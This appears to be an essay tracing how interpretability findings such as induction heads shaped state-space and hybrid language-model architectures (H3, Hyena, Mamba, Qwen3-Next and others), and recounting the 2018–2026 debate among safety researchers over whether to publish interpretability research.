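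Many function vector heads also start out as induction heads and change during training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one. The original hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, now looks too strong if in-context learning includes learning from examples. Engineers borrowed the idea that induction heads retrieve and copy earlier material, which has held up well. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance performance on synthetic sequences, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

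### H3 and the recall tests

In a state space model, the memory x changes with each token:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ
yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here u is the input, y is the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. The computation needed for each new token doesn't depend on how much text came before, which makes these models attractive for long texts. But they lagged behind transformers on language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues designed two small tests based on the work on induction heads.

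In the induction test, the model reads 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 20. A special marker appears once in the middle and again at the end, and the model must output whatever followed it the first time. In the other test, associative recall, the model must return the value that was paired with a given key earlier in the sequence. For example, after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the answer is 2.

Two-layer transformers scored 100% on both the induction and associative recall tests. On induction, S4D, a state space model, scored 35.6%, and Gated State Spaces, a model designed for language, scored 6.8%, hardly better than the 5% expected from guessing. They did better on associative recall, with 86% and 78%, but guessing gets 25% on that test. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could neither store the token that follows a particular event nor compare tokens in different parts of the text.

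They designed the H3 layer to supply both:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three learned projections of the input, as in attention, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The shift part is a state space model that holds the last few inputs, so it can pass on the previous token's key. The diagonal part can hold information for the rest of the text. The table follows one head, which handles the key "a", through the text "a 2 c 4 a". It simplifies a solution the team worked out by hand.

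| Step | a | 2 | c | 4 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: is this token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted K: was the previous token "a"? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V: the value, if there is one | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Shifted K times V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory: running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q: is this token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output: Q times memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

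Like the earlier head in the "Ada Lovelace" example, the shift makes the previous token available. But an induction head can handle any key because it compares the current token with every earlier one, while the team's hand-made solution needs a separate head for each key. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tests, which used a tiny vocabulary.

The next comparison used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. All the models had about 125 million weights, and the transformer's perplexity was 20.6.

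| Main layer | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, the H3 model came within 0.4 perplexity points of the transformer, while models using older layers were at least 3.4 points behind. When both models had two attention layers, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by only 0.2 points. Adding those two layers to the Gated State Spaces model reduced its perplexity by 4.2 points, more than replacing its main layer with H3 did. This is probably because two attention layers are enough to form induction heads, so the model no longer needs another way to recall earlier tokens.

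The results that made H3 well known and alarmed some safety researchers came from the hybrid. With 2.7 billion weights, it reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large and varied text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. A version with 1.3 billion weights generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. These results depended heavily on the attention layers and on FlashConv, an algorithm that runs state space layers efficiently on graphics chips. Fu and colleagues say that Harsh Mehta and colleagues had already mixed attention with Gated State Spaces.

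### Hyena and the problem with the tests

The H3 results left open whether a model could do without attention completely. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, thought it might, partly because the work on induction heads suggested that attention uses only a small part of its capacity on language. Some of the H3 team took part. Their design uses long convolutions, in which each output is a weighted sum of earlier inputs and the weights depend only on how far back each input is. Hyena alternates these with multiplications:

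zₙ₊₁(t) = xₙ(t) · (hₙ ∗ zₙ)(t)

The first z is the value projection of the input, each xₙ is another projection, and hₙ ∗ zₙ is a convolution with a learned filter hₙ. H3 is the special case with two rounds and filters from state space models.

The team made associative recall harder by lengthening the text and enlarging the vocabulary. With 131,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 30, a two-layer Hyena scored 97.2%, and H3 scored 0.6%. At 30,000 tokens, Hyena scored 100% and a transformer scored 32.4%. Attention solves the short version perfectly, so the transformer probably scored low because it is hard to train on such long sequences. On the Pile, a Hyena model with 355 million weights had a perplexity of 9.2, compared with 9.1 for a transformer, and took about a fifth less computation to train.

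The tests on which Hyena seemed to match transformers were too easy in another way. For *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, a team that included people from both earlier projects, trained 17 models of different designs and sizes on the same data. The best attention-free models still trailed transformers by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. The team then sorted the tokens by whether recall would help predict them. If "Tim Rice" has appeared in a text and "Tim" comes up again, a model can find "Rice" by looking back. Tokens that could be recalled this way, and that completed pairs rare in the training data, made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. A transformer with 70 million weights predicted them better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

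The earlier tests had missed this because each required recalling only one value, at a fixed position, from a tiny vocabulary. Ordinary text requires many recalls at different distances, so Arora's team introduced multi-query recall. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the model might have to give the values for A, C, F, E and B in turn. Attention solved this task with vectors of 64 numbers at every length tried. Hyena, H3 and similar models needed wider vectors as the text got longer, because a filter that depends only on distance has to cover every distance at which a match might occur.

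Arora and colleagues tested this explanation by building BaseConv, a layer with only one convolution and one multiplication, and adding attention to three of the model's layers in different ways. The table gives perplexity on the Pile for models with about 360 million weights.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 |
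| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| BaseConv with attention for random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 |
| BaseConv with attention for tokens seen earlier in the text | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| BaseConv with full attention in three layers | 8.59 | 1.95 |

The comparison between random and repeated tokens is the best evidence in this line of research that understanding a failure helped to fix it. Attention helped when the model used it at tokens where recall was possible, but not at randomly chosen ones. The last row supports the same conclusion as the H3 hybrid, since BaseConv alone was worse than H3 and Hyena but beat the transformer once three attention layers were added. Full attention also did much better than attention for repeated tokens only, so these layers must do more than retrieve exact repeats.

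### Mamba

Another way to deal with fixed filters is to make them depend on the text. Also in December 2023, Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let the matrices of a state space model change with each token. In the simplest case the memory h is a single number, and the update is

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

The model calculates the gate gₜ from the current token, a mechanism Gu and Dao call selection. If gₜ is near 0, as it might be for a filler such as "um", the memory stays as it was, and if gₜ is near 1, the new token replaces its contents.

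Gu and Dao motivated Mamba's design with two small tests: the induction test, which they credited to Olsson's group, and selective copying, in which the model must reproduce certain tokens and ignore irrelevant ones between them. They combined several architectures with several inner layers and found that selection accounted for most of the success on selective copying. Inside H3's design, an ordinary state space layer scored 57.0% and a selective layer 99.7%. Without H3's multiplications, the ordinary layer scored 18.3% and the selective one 97.0%. On the induction test, a small Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens made no mistakes on sequences of more than a million, while no other method worked beyond twice its training length.

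Mamba also did well on real text. With 2.8 billion weights, it reached a perplexity of 6.22 on the Pile, against 6.73 for Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. It averaged 63.3% on a set of common-sense questions, compared with 61.7% for a Pythia model more than twice as large.

The million-token result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model had to remember only one association. A fixed-size memory can keep one fact for as long as necessary, but Arora and colleagues proved that the memory of a recurrent model like this has to grow with the number of pairs it must recall. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) adds that Mamba recognises repeated sequences but needs more context than a transformer before it starts completing them.

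### Hybrids in large models

Most engineers who wanted the efficiency of a fixed-size memory therefore kept some attention. According to *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026), a hybrid with a small share of attention layers beat both a pure transformer and a pure state space model in a controlled comparison of models with eight billion weights. In a typical hybrid, layers that need little computation compress the text, and a few attention layers look things up in it. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) likewise explains that hybrids keep full attention in some layers to preserve retrieval from long texts.

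Several companies released large hybrids in 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Maker and date | Weights | Cheaper layers | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | MiniMax, January 2025 | 456 billion | Linear attention | 1 layer in 8 |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba, September 2025 | 80 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | IBM, October 2025 | 32 billion | Mamba-2 | 1 in 10 |
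| Kimi Linear | Moonshot, October 2025 | 48 billion | Variant of Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia, December 2025 | 30 billion | Mamba-2 | About 1 in 5 |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba, February 2026 | 397 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |

There are many other hybrids, including Falcon-H1, Zamba2 and Jet-Nemotron, all mentioned in the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). 李娜 (2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, reports that GLM-5.3-Flash combines ideas from Kimi and DeepSeek. In that model, 34 of the 45 layers are of one type, close to Kimi Linear's three-to-one ratio. The research institute Ai2 has also released Olmicro, a family of small open hybrids (Local Model Watch, *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models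 are hybrids.

The gain has mostly held in larger models. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear did better than a full-attention model trained the same way and needed up to 75% less memory for the keys and values of earlier tokens. But MiniMax went back to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025. Its team explained that hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but were weaker at multi-step reasoning in larger models.

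The companies mostly credit the engineering work closest to their own designs. IBM and Nvidia took their low-compute layers from Mamba-2, Tri Dao and Albert Gu's successor to Mamba. Mamba-2 builds on Mamba and H3, and H3 drew on research into induction heads. The recall tests have spread more widely than any single layer. Dao and Gu tested Mamba-2 on multi-query recall, and Moonshot's team did the same with Kimi Linear. MiniMax argued in its report on MiniMax-Text-01 that models with only linear attention are unsuitable as large language models because they are bad at retrieval, which in-context learning requires. The reasoning behind H3 was similar.

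The line behind Gated DeltaNet is quite different. Its memory is a matrix S that stores values v under keys k. Leaving out the gate, which shrinks old contents, S changes with each token by

ΔS = β (v − S k) kᵀ

Here S k is the value the memory currently returns for the key, and β is the step size. This is the delta rule again, which Rescorla and Wagner also reached from animal experiments. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied it to linear attention in February 2021, ten months before the first description of induction heads. They too tested their models on recalling stored pairs.

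### Would hybrids have come anyway?

Associative recall was a familiar test long before 2022. Fu and colleagues took their version from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others on networks with rapidly changing weights. Arora and colleagues trace the subject to 1969, when neural network researchers, influenced by psychological models of human memory, tried to build systems that could retrieve one item when given another. Older research on minds therefore deserves at least as much credit for the test as interpretability does.

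The other ingredients also had separate origins. Mehta's group combined attention with state space layers before H3. Gu and Dao point out that the gates in older recurrent networks are a special case of selection, and that researchers had already tried letting parts of a state space model vary with the input. The main obstacle had been speed. If the matrices are the same for every token, a computer can process a whole training text as one convolution, but selection makes that impossible. Gu and Dao got around this with an algorithm that keeps the memory in the fastest part of a graphics chip, a technique they could not have learned from studying induction heads.

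The work on induction heads gave engineers a reason to take recall seriously. Researchers had many toy tests to choose from, and Olsson and colleagues offered evidence that recall accounted for much of what transformers gain from context. The H3 team built its layer around that claim, and when used without attention, the layer performed much better than its predecessors. Good attention-free models probably arrived some months earlier because of this finding.

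Even so, engineers could have learned the same lesson without looking inside a model. Arora and colleagues traced most of the gap to recall by comparing predictions on different types of token, which requires only a model's outputs. Anyone investigating why state space models lagged behind would very likely have tried this eventually. Research on induction heads seems to have made little difference to hybrids in particular, because mixing in attention worked before anyone had explained why.

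Some of the newer research on hybrids would be harder to replace in this way. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that when a hybrid retrieves something, its low-compute layers build the query that the attention layers then use. The paper argues that this determines which layers designers can remove or redesign without harming retrieval. A model's outputs alone wouldn't reveal how the layers divide the task, although designers could still find removable layers by trial and error.

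## The dispute over publishing interpretability research, 2018–2026

The H3 team could build on the study of induction heads because Anthropic had published it online. Some safety researchers had worried for years that sharing results this way would help people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Two safety organisations had already restricted what their staff could share.

### Secrecy before H3

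The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked mainly on mathematical theories of how a very capable AI would reason, hoping to make it possible to build one safely. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, announced that most new results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

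One reason was that MIRI couldn't tell in advance what kind of understanding it would find. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower bounds for each result instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It is a real discovery about arithmetic, but it will never make ordinary calculations faster. Probability theory can't classify a photograph of a cat by itself, and an engineer can build a classifier without thinking much about it, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought MIRI should spread a theory of safe AI as widely as possible if it turned out to be like interval arithmetic, but that publishing one more like probability theory might lead to stronger AI five or ten years later. He conceded that this mattered less if powerful AI was close, because new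 theory would then have little time to influence it.

Soares also argued that researchers tended to flinch away from ideas they suspected might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. Writing for outsiders took time too, and he thought outsiders got little from half-finished ideas. He admitted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with people elsewhere who cared about the same problems.

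In December 2020 MIRI reported only limited progress on the research it had kept private. Outsiders have not seen most of that research, so they cannot judge whether it would have gone better if done publicly.

Conjecture, a London start-up whose work was closer to interpretability, wrote a more detailed set of rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Staff may discuss a secret project only with people named on a list, and a private one only with certain groups, such as another safety organisation. Any new technical project that could conceivably lead to capability progress starts out secret. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, knows every secret and settles doubtful cases. Anyone who leaks deliberately, including a senior manager, loses their job, but people who leak by mistake generally don't. The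 rules even cover Conjecture's interest in a published technique for faster training, since knowing of that interest could draw other people's attention to the technique.

According to a calculation in Conjecture's policy, if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. Conjecture concluded that it couldn't tell everyone everything, but it still published interpretability research. In December 2022 its researchers posted early results on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate the concepts mixed together in a model's activity. Sparse autoencoders later became one of the field's main tools.

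### Differential publishing

H3 appeared that same month. Lawrence Chan recalled in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that people in AI safety discussed it on Twitter as a capability advance that had come out of interpretability. That discussion started his conversation with Marius Hobbhahn, which led to their post of 21 April 2023, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. By then, researchers had confirmed that the work on induction heads was a core motivation for two of their capability papers.

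In favor of publishing, Hobbhahn and Chan argued that alignment is probably hard enough to need many people who build on one another's work. Newcomers rarely see private documents, academics need publications for their careers, and people check their results more carefully if strangers will read them. Against it, they argued that a researcher can publish a private result later but can't reliably withdraw a published one, and that most people at a machine-learning conference care more about capability than alignment. Because a few results matter far more than the rest, a researcher who has published five minor findings without doing harm has learned little about whether a major one would be safe to publish.

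They propose differential publishing, which means choosing how widely to share each result according to how much it helps safety compared with capability. A researcher can send a draft to a few trusted people, post it on a forum such as LessWrong, whose readers are unusually likely to care about alignment, put a paper on a preprint server, or submit it to a conference. These choices don't always limit the audience. Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly switches from memorising its training examples to a general solution, spread among academics after his Twitter thread went viral.

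Hobbhahn and Chan thought foundational findings were the riskiest, because they can lead to new architectures or training methods. They considered probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity, safer, and another example of a known type of circuit safer still. They gave the example of superposition, in which networks appear to store more concepts than they have units by letting the concepts overlap. A breakthrough in understanding superposition could greatly improve interpretability, but might also make transformers something like ten times cheaper to run. They advised researchers who were unsure to ask someone more senior, and told beginners not to worry much about a first project.

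It is unclear how this advice would have applied to the induction-head paper in March 2022. The paper described one mechanism in existing models and proposed no new architecture, so it seemed relatively safe to publish. But it also suggested that the mechanism accounted for most in-context learning, which is among the most foundational claims about transformers.

The two also asked several people for their opinions. One, identified only as Richard, thought publishing almost everything was "really straightforwardly good". He ranked capability gains from interpretability so low among his worries that he suspected the objections came more from a moral rule against contributing to harm than from any estimate of the consequences.

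### Sharing only with people who promise restraint

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, had taken a more cautious position earlier that month. He supported interpretability and guessed that it was not yet close to any insight that would greatly improve capabilities. Closing the field then would have slowed its growth. But he expected that if it ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would find serious capability improvements first, and researchers would have to start working in private before then. He wanted a network across organisations whose members would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He also said that people who want AI research kept private should start with work openly aimed at capabilities.

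In reply, a commenter called 1a3orn argued that much of interpretability is software, which gets better because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. 1a3orn thought people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine interpretability as a theory that one big insight could complete. Looking five years ahead, 1a3orn preferred a world where capabilities are six months further along but everyone can easily look inside their models, and does, to one where capabilities are six months behind and the tools don't exist. Soares had already granted that sharing less widely does real harm to research, so they disagreed mainly about how much harm it does and how dangerous the insights would be.

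A network like this would also leak. By Conjecture's method, 200 members who are each 99% reliable would have only a 13% chance of keeping everything private. To raise that to 90%, each member would have to be about 99.95% reliable. The calculation assumes that people leak independently and that a single leak counts as total failure. The second assumption is too strict for a network meant only to slow the spread of ideas. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* suggests learning from military research, which has to reach other researchers without becoming public. It points out that safety researchers have an easier task because no enemy is trying very hard to infiltrate their network.

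Membership is a more awkward problem. Commenters on the April post pointed out that Anthropic published more interpretability research than anyone else and had made no promise to avoid capability work. Some thought its interpretability team should be judged separately, since it probably chose its own research directions and would be happy to make models better understood without making them smarter. Others expected team members to want to impress their colleagues, who were most excited by work connected to better models. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence from inside the company. Soares's condition would have either excluded Anthropic, whose work had set off the argument, or divided it internally.

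James Payor, another commenter, was glad to have read Anthropic's research on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had probably been harmful. Publishing would draw more people into interpretability, but Payor said it had also inspired the work on Hyena. He preferred invitation-only workshops and wondered about a website where authors choose who can read each paper, although he couldn't quite picture it working. Without something better, he would have kept such research within a single group.

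### Whether safety can have its own insights

Lucius Bushnaq made the most pessimistic argument. By the time of the debate transcribed in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), he was an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, the safety organisation that Hobbhahn co-founded in May 2023. In his comment for Hobbhahn and Chan, he said interpretability had failed to improve capabilities mainly because it was still very bad at understanding networks. To detect deception reliably, he thought, researchers would probably have to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that was roughly as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Engineers had found current architectures largely by guesswork, so someone with that much understanding could probably design far better ones.

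A commenter on the same post, using the same test of rewriting a network by hand, called safety and capability "all one tech tree". The commenter doubted that a theory of neural networks would divide into safety and capability any more neatly than quantum mechanics divides into one part for nuclear reactors and another for bombs. A few insights might favour safety, but researchers would often learn which ones only years after publishing them.

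If this is right, the results that safety needs most are also the most dangerous to publish. Bushnaq wanted safety researchers to set up vetting and confidentiality agreements in advance, even ones that relied only on honour, because they would have less time to do it later. The danger could also grow as models get larger. One commenter on Soares's post had doubted that interpretability would lead to capability gains, since most advances seemed to come from people trying out changes to architectures. In a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others, he heard the counterargument that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so engineers might start looking for ideas in interpretability.

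Nanda agreed with Bushnaq that real understanding would help both safety and capability. But he thought that it would still be far better on balance than most capabilities work, and that a strong correlation between the two benefits doesn't make them equal. Stephen Casper thought it might be especially important to publish methods that make networks easier to interpret but reduce their performance, because engineers who care only about performance have little reason to use them.

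A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* proposed studying models' values specifically, and gave two examples. Anthropic had explored transformers broadly, and capability papers had used the results. Team Shard had tried to understand values, and this led to activation additions, a method for steering models. The commenter also advised researchers to report only findings that bear on the safety problem they set out to study. Someone replied that broad research is more likely to reveal problems nobody knew to target. Two examples are weak evidence for a rule, and activation additions are not clearly a safety technique, because engineers can also use steering to get more capable behaviour.

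### Choosing what to study

Nanda thought the decision to publish mattered less than the choice of what to research. If publishing a result would do harm, he wrote, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He also cared more about what the field rewards than about publication. Before publishing, he would ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. He didn't think people should try to trace more indirect effects, such as the effects of growing the field, because this was too difficult and would paralyse them.

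He firmly opposed secrecy. Interpretability methods still worked poorly, and he thought they would improve faster if the field were large. He later added, in the discussion of the H3 case study, that barriers to sharing would be toxic to such a field. He also saw it as a gain when people moved from capabilities into interpretability.

An academic at the University of Melbourne supported this in a comment on the April post. He said his colleagues were already publishing stacks of papers on computer vision and machine learning, and would continue whatever safety researchers decided. If he persuaded some of them to study interpretability, he expected them to do it for interest or prestige and to drift towards topics useful for both purposes. He still thought this was better than their current work. He added that persuading them would also weaken the influence of LessWrong's norms on what gets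 published.

Casper's view was closer to Nanda's than to Soares's. He wrote that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it, because other people can copy or misuse it. He also thought that people who do risky work should have no financial stake in the result. He doubted that mechanistic interpretability should be the main worry. In his view, training on human feedback, also regarded as alignment research, was changing the world at the time, while much interpretability work might not matter to engineers for either alignment or capabilities.

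Researchers trying to choose safer projects have to choose before they know the results. MIRI had adopted its policy because nobody could predict what a given insight would make possible, and a researcher deciding whether to publish at least knows what the insight is. Casper's rule works well if a safer project of similar value exists. If Bushnaq is right, there may be none, because the understanding needed to detect deception is itself risky. Nanda made such an exception for superposition, which he considered one of the biggest open problems in the field. He thought solving it was well worth any help it gave to capabilities.

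Steven Byrnes faces the same choice with research on the brain, where he considers it riskier to explain the cortex than the innate drives. In a reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023), he said he keeps an idea to himself if nobody could reach artificial general intelligence without discovering it. If the idea is true, someone else will eventually publish it, and he can discuss it freely then. This rule would cover an account of how the cortex learns, if future AI learns the same way. Waiting for someone else to publish makes less sense for an account of the innate drives, because engineers could build a powerful system without one. Under this rule, other safety researchers lose any head start the idea would have given them. Byrnes found deciding case by case "super annoying and stressful" and said he would never know whether he had decided correctly, but he still preferred it to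 a blanket policy.

### How the numbers change the verdict

People on both sides cited the fact that far more people worked on capabilities than on interpretability. One commenter on the April post argued that publishing therefore had to help interpretability more in relative terms. In the discussion of the case study, the same imbalance was cited as a reason to expect that most insights would serve capabilities.

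An example with invented numbers shows how each can be right. Let S be the number of safety researchers who need a result and will get it only if it is published. Let C be the number of capability researchers who could actually use it. Suppose that each of the safety researchers produces 0.5 units of benefit on average, and each of the capability researchers 0.1 units of harm. The net value of publishing is then

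0.5 S − 0.1 C

so publishing is worthwhile as long as C is less than five times S.

| Invented case | S | C | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow finding about one circuit | 200 | 100 | 100 | 10 | +90 |
| General finding about architectures | 200 | 2,000 | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| The same general finding, with a larger safety field | 600 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | +100 |
| Narrow finding that 190 of the 200 already have privately | 10 | 100 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

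The formula omits the total number of capability researchers because most of them can't use a narrow finding. The third case supports Nanda's wish for a large field, since a result that was too dangerous to publish becomes worth publishing once enough safety researchers need it. The last case supports Soares, because publishing adds little if a trusted network already reaches nearly everyone who needs a result.

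The verdict also depends on what would have happened without publication. If engineers would soon have found the general result themselves, and half of the harm would therefore have happened anyway, the harm from publishing in the second case falls from 200 to 100 and the net value is zero.

Adding up harm person by person may also be wrong, because it takes only one team to turn a finding into a new architecture. Suppose each capability researcher who could use the finding has a one in 1,000 chance of doing this. The chance that at least one succeeds is

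1 − 0.999^C

which is about 10% for 100 researchers, 86% for 2,000 and 98% for 4,000. Beyond a few thousand, extra readers add almost no risk. In that situation, moving from a private draft to a widely read forum could matter more than moving from the forum to a conference.

Nobody knows how much publication norms affect capabilities or the risk of extinction. In the comments on the April post, one person guessed that the norms could change the speed of capability progress by about 10%, and that this might raise or lower the chance of human extinction by between 0.1% and 1%. Another agreed that the effect on capabilities could be substantial, but expected the norms to slow interpretability too and to do more harm than good. The two then discussed a bet on whether good machine-learning engineers, asked for the ten best things to read, would name any of Chris Olah's interpretability work. One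 put the odds at about four to one against, while the other was willing to bet that they would, but only at two to one in his favour.

### What caution cost

In October 2023, a LessWrong user called 307th complained in *I Would Have Solved Alignment* that people worried about AI risk had started to treat slowing AI down as an end in itself. The post lists several resulting harms. Researchers don't talk freely even with one another, and they avoid some topics, often the promising ones, because nobody can work out how to build an aligned general intelligence without learning something about how to build one at all. They also withhold alignment research from the people who build the leading systems. And if everyone who worries about AI risk leaves the field, governments will find that most AI experts think there is nothing to worry about.

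The post's best evidence comes from MIRI, whose secrecy policy was still in force. Someone who had worked with MIRI's researchers thought they had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security), avoiding discussion of their work even with other alignment researchers. The fear was that the MIRI leaders' way of thinking, which was thought to be useful for both alignment and capability, would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI. The former colleague thought there had been too little evidence for this and that the researchers should have shared more. In 2018 Soares had wanted secrecy partly so that researchers could think without censoring themselves. It may have helped them do that, but it also cut them off from others who could have used or corrected their ideas.

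The rest of the post is mostly argument. It can't show how many good ideas went unpublished, and its title is a joke. Byrnes disliked the mocking tone but accepted that the downsides were real. He objected to 307th's advice in the comments to stop thinking about whether one's work speeds up AI and consider only how to reduce the risk. Some actions speed up AI a great deal but barely improve safety, and someone who ignores the first effect won't notice them.

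Byrnes is right that a harm doesn't disappear just because it is unpleasant to think about. But 307th also offered a psychological explanation that is harder to dismiss. The good and bad effects of research are both vague and indirect, and frightened people find the bad ones more believable. Hobbhahn and Chan had met newcomers who were paralysed by the thought that their first project might be dangerous. Nanda had often seen the same thing, and told such newcomers to "chill out" because an unsupervised first project was unlikely to produce good research, let alone a capability advance.

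Restraint in publishing also affects who builds AI. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that researchers who take the risks seriously are the most likely to hold back. The fastest progress would then come from teams that like to share their work and expect alignment to happen without special effort.

### Publication in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 most interpretability researchers were publishing openly, including some who had warned about the dangers of doing so. That January, Sharkey and colleagues released a list of the field's open problems. Its signatories included Bushnaq, Nanda and Casper, who had all contributed to the 2023 debate, as well as researchers from Anthropic. Signing was consistent with Bushnaq's earlier position, since he had called for secrecy to begin once the field achieved fundamental insights, and the list mostly described problems it had not yet solved.

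Companies released tools as well as papers. Google DeepMind, where Nanda worked, released a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open models in 2024 and a second set in December 2025. Anthropic made software for tracing circuits in language models freely available in May 2025. This is close to the future 1a3orn had hoped for, in which many people use and improve the same tools.

Attitudes to capability gains had changed too. In August 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, held a meeting on the field's next five years. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, posted his contribution, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, in advance. In it he lists H3 among the field's successes and calls for more concrete wins in improving models. In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan had treated H3 as a reason to be careful. Potts was writing for sceptics who thought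 interpretability had achieved nothing, and his position was not new in academia. But he could now take it at a meeting that Anthropic, a leading safety-minded laboratory, had helped to organise.

The laboratories were much less open about capabilities. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal reviews and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months, largely to protect its lead over competitors. A company with rules like these can publish an interpretability result and withhold the part that improves its models without outsiders being able to tell.

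MIRI's rule covers less work than it once did, because in early 2024 the organisation announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of technical research. No one has announced building the closed network that Soares wanted. In 2026 researchers were still publishing interpretability methods, including Mechanist, despite its capability gains. Most private interpretability research takes place inside companies, whose staff are free to use it to build stronger models.

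## Measuring how much capability comes from understanding models, 2023–2026

In 2023, hardly anyone in the dispute over publishing could name a lasting capability gain from interpretability. Lawrence Chan knew of none that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or survived further scaling. In another online discussion, someone asked for a single leading result that such research had decisively influenced, and another person suggested Hyena, if it performed as well as its paper claimed.

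Chan didn't think this settled the matter. Few capability advances of any kind last, so each case gives little information, and a single lasting advance could have a very large effect. A commenter on the H3 case study pointed out that interpretability had produced just as few improvements in alignment. If the tools were too weak, as Lucius Bushnaq believed, gains should have begun to appear as the tools improved.

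*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts, cites an older counterexample. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the units in a copy of AlexNet responded to, and saw that the early layers missed some kinds of detail and produced artefacts. They reduced the patches in the first layer from 11 pixels across to 7 and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4. The error rate of a single network, counting its five best guesses, fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. The gain was real, but within a year other designers had overtaken it using patches 3 pixels across.

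### Attention sinks

The weights that an attention head gives to the tokens it can see must add up to one. If token i has the score xᵢ, its weight is

wᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

If an attention head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current name and the name is new, it has nothing to retrieve, but it must still distribute all of its weight. Trained models put much of this spare weight on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) called these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They argued that training can easily make the first tokens a place for unneeded attention because every later token can attend to them.

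In *When Attention Sink Emerges* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues found that a sink stores extra attention and may contribute nothing to the values that the head passes on. When they replaced the formula above with one whose attention weights need not add up to one, no sinks appeared in models with up to a billion parameters.

The discovery came out of an engineering problem. MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* recounts that Guangxuan Xiao, an intern at Meta in the summer of 2023, had to make a model handle conversations longer than its training texts. A language model saves the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, so the memory it needs grows with the text. The obvious way to limit this growth is to keep only the most recent tokens, but when Xiao and his colleagues tried it, the model broke down as soon as the first tokens dropped out.

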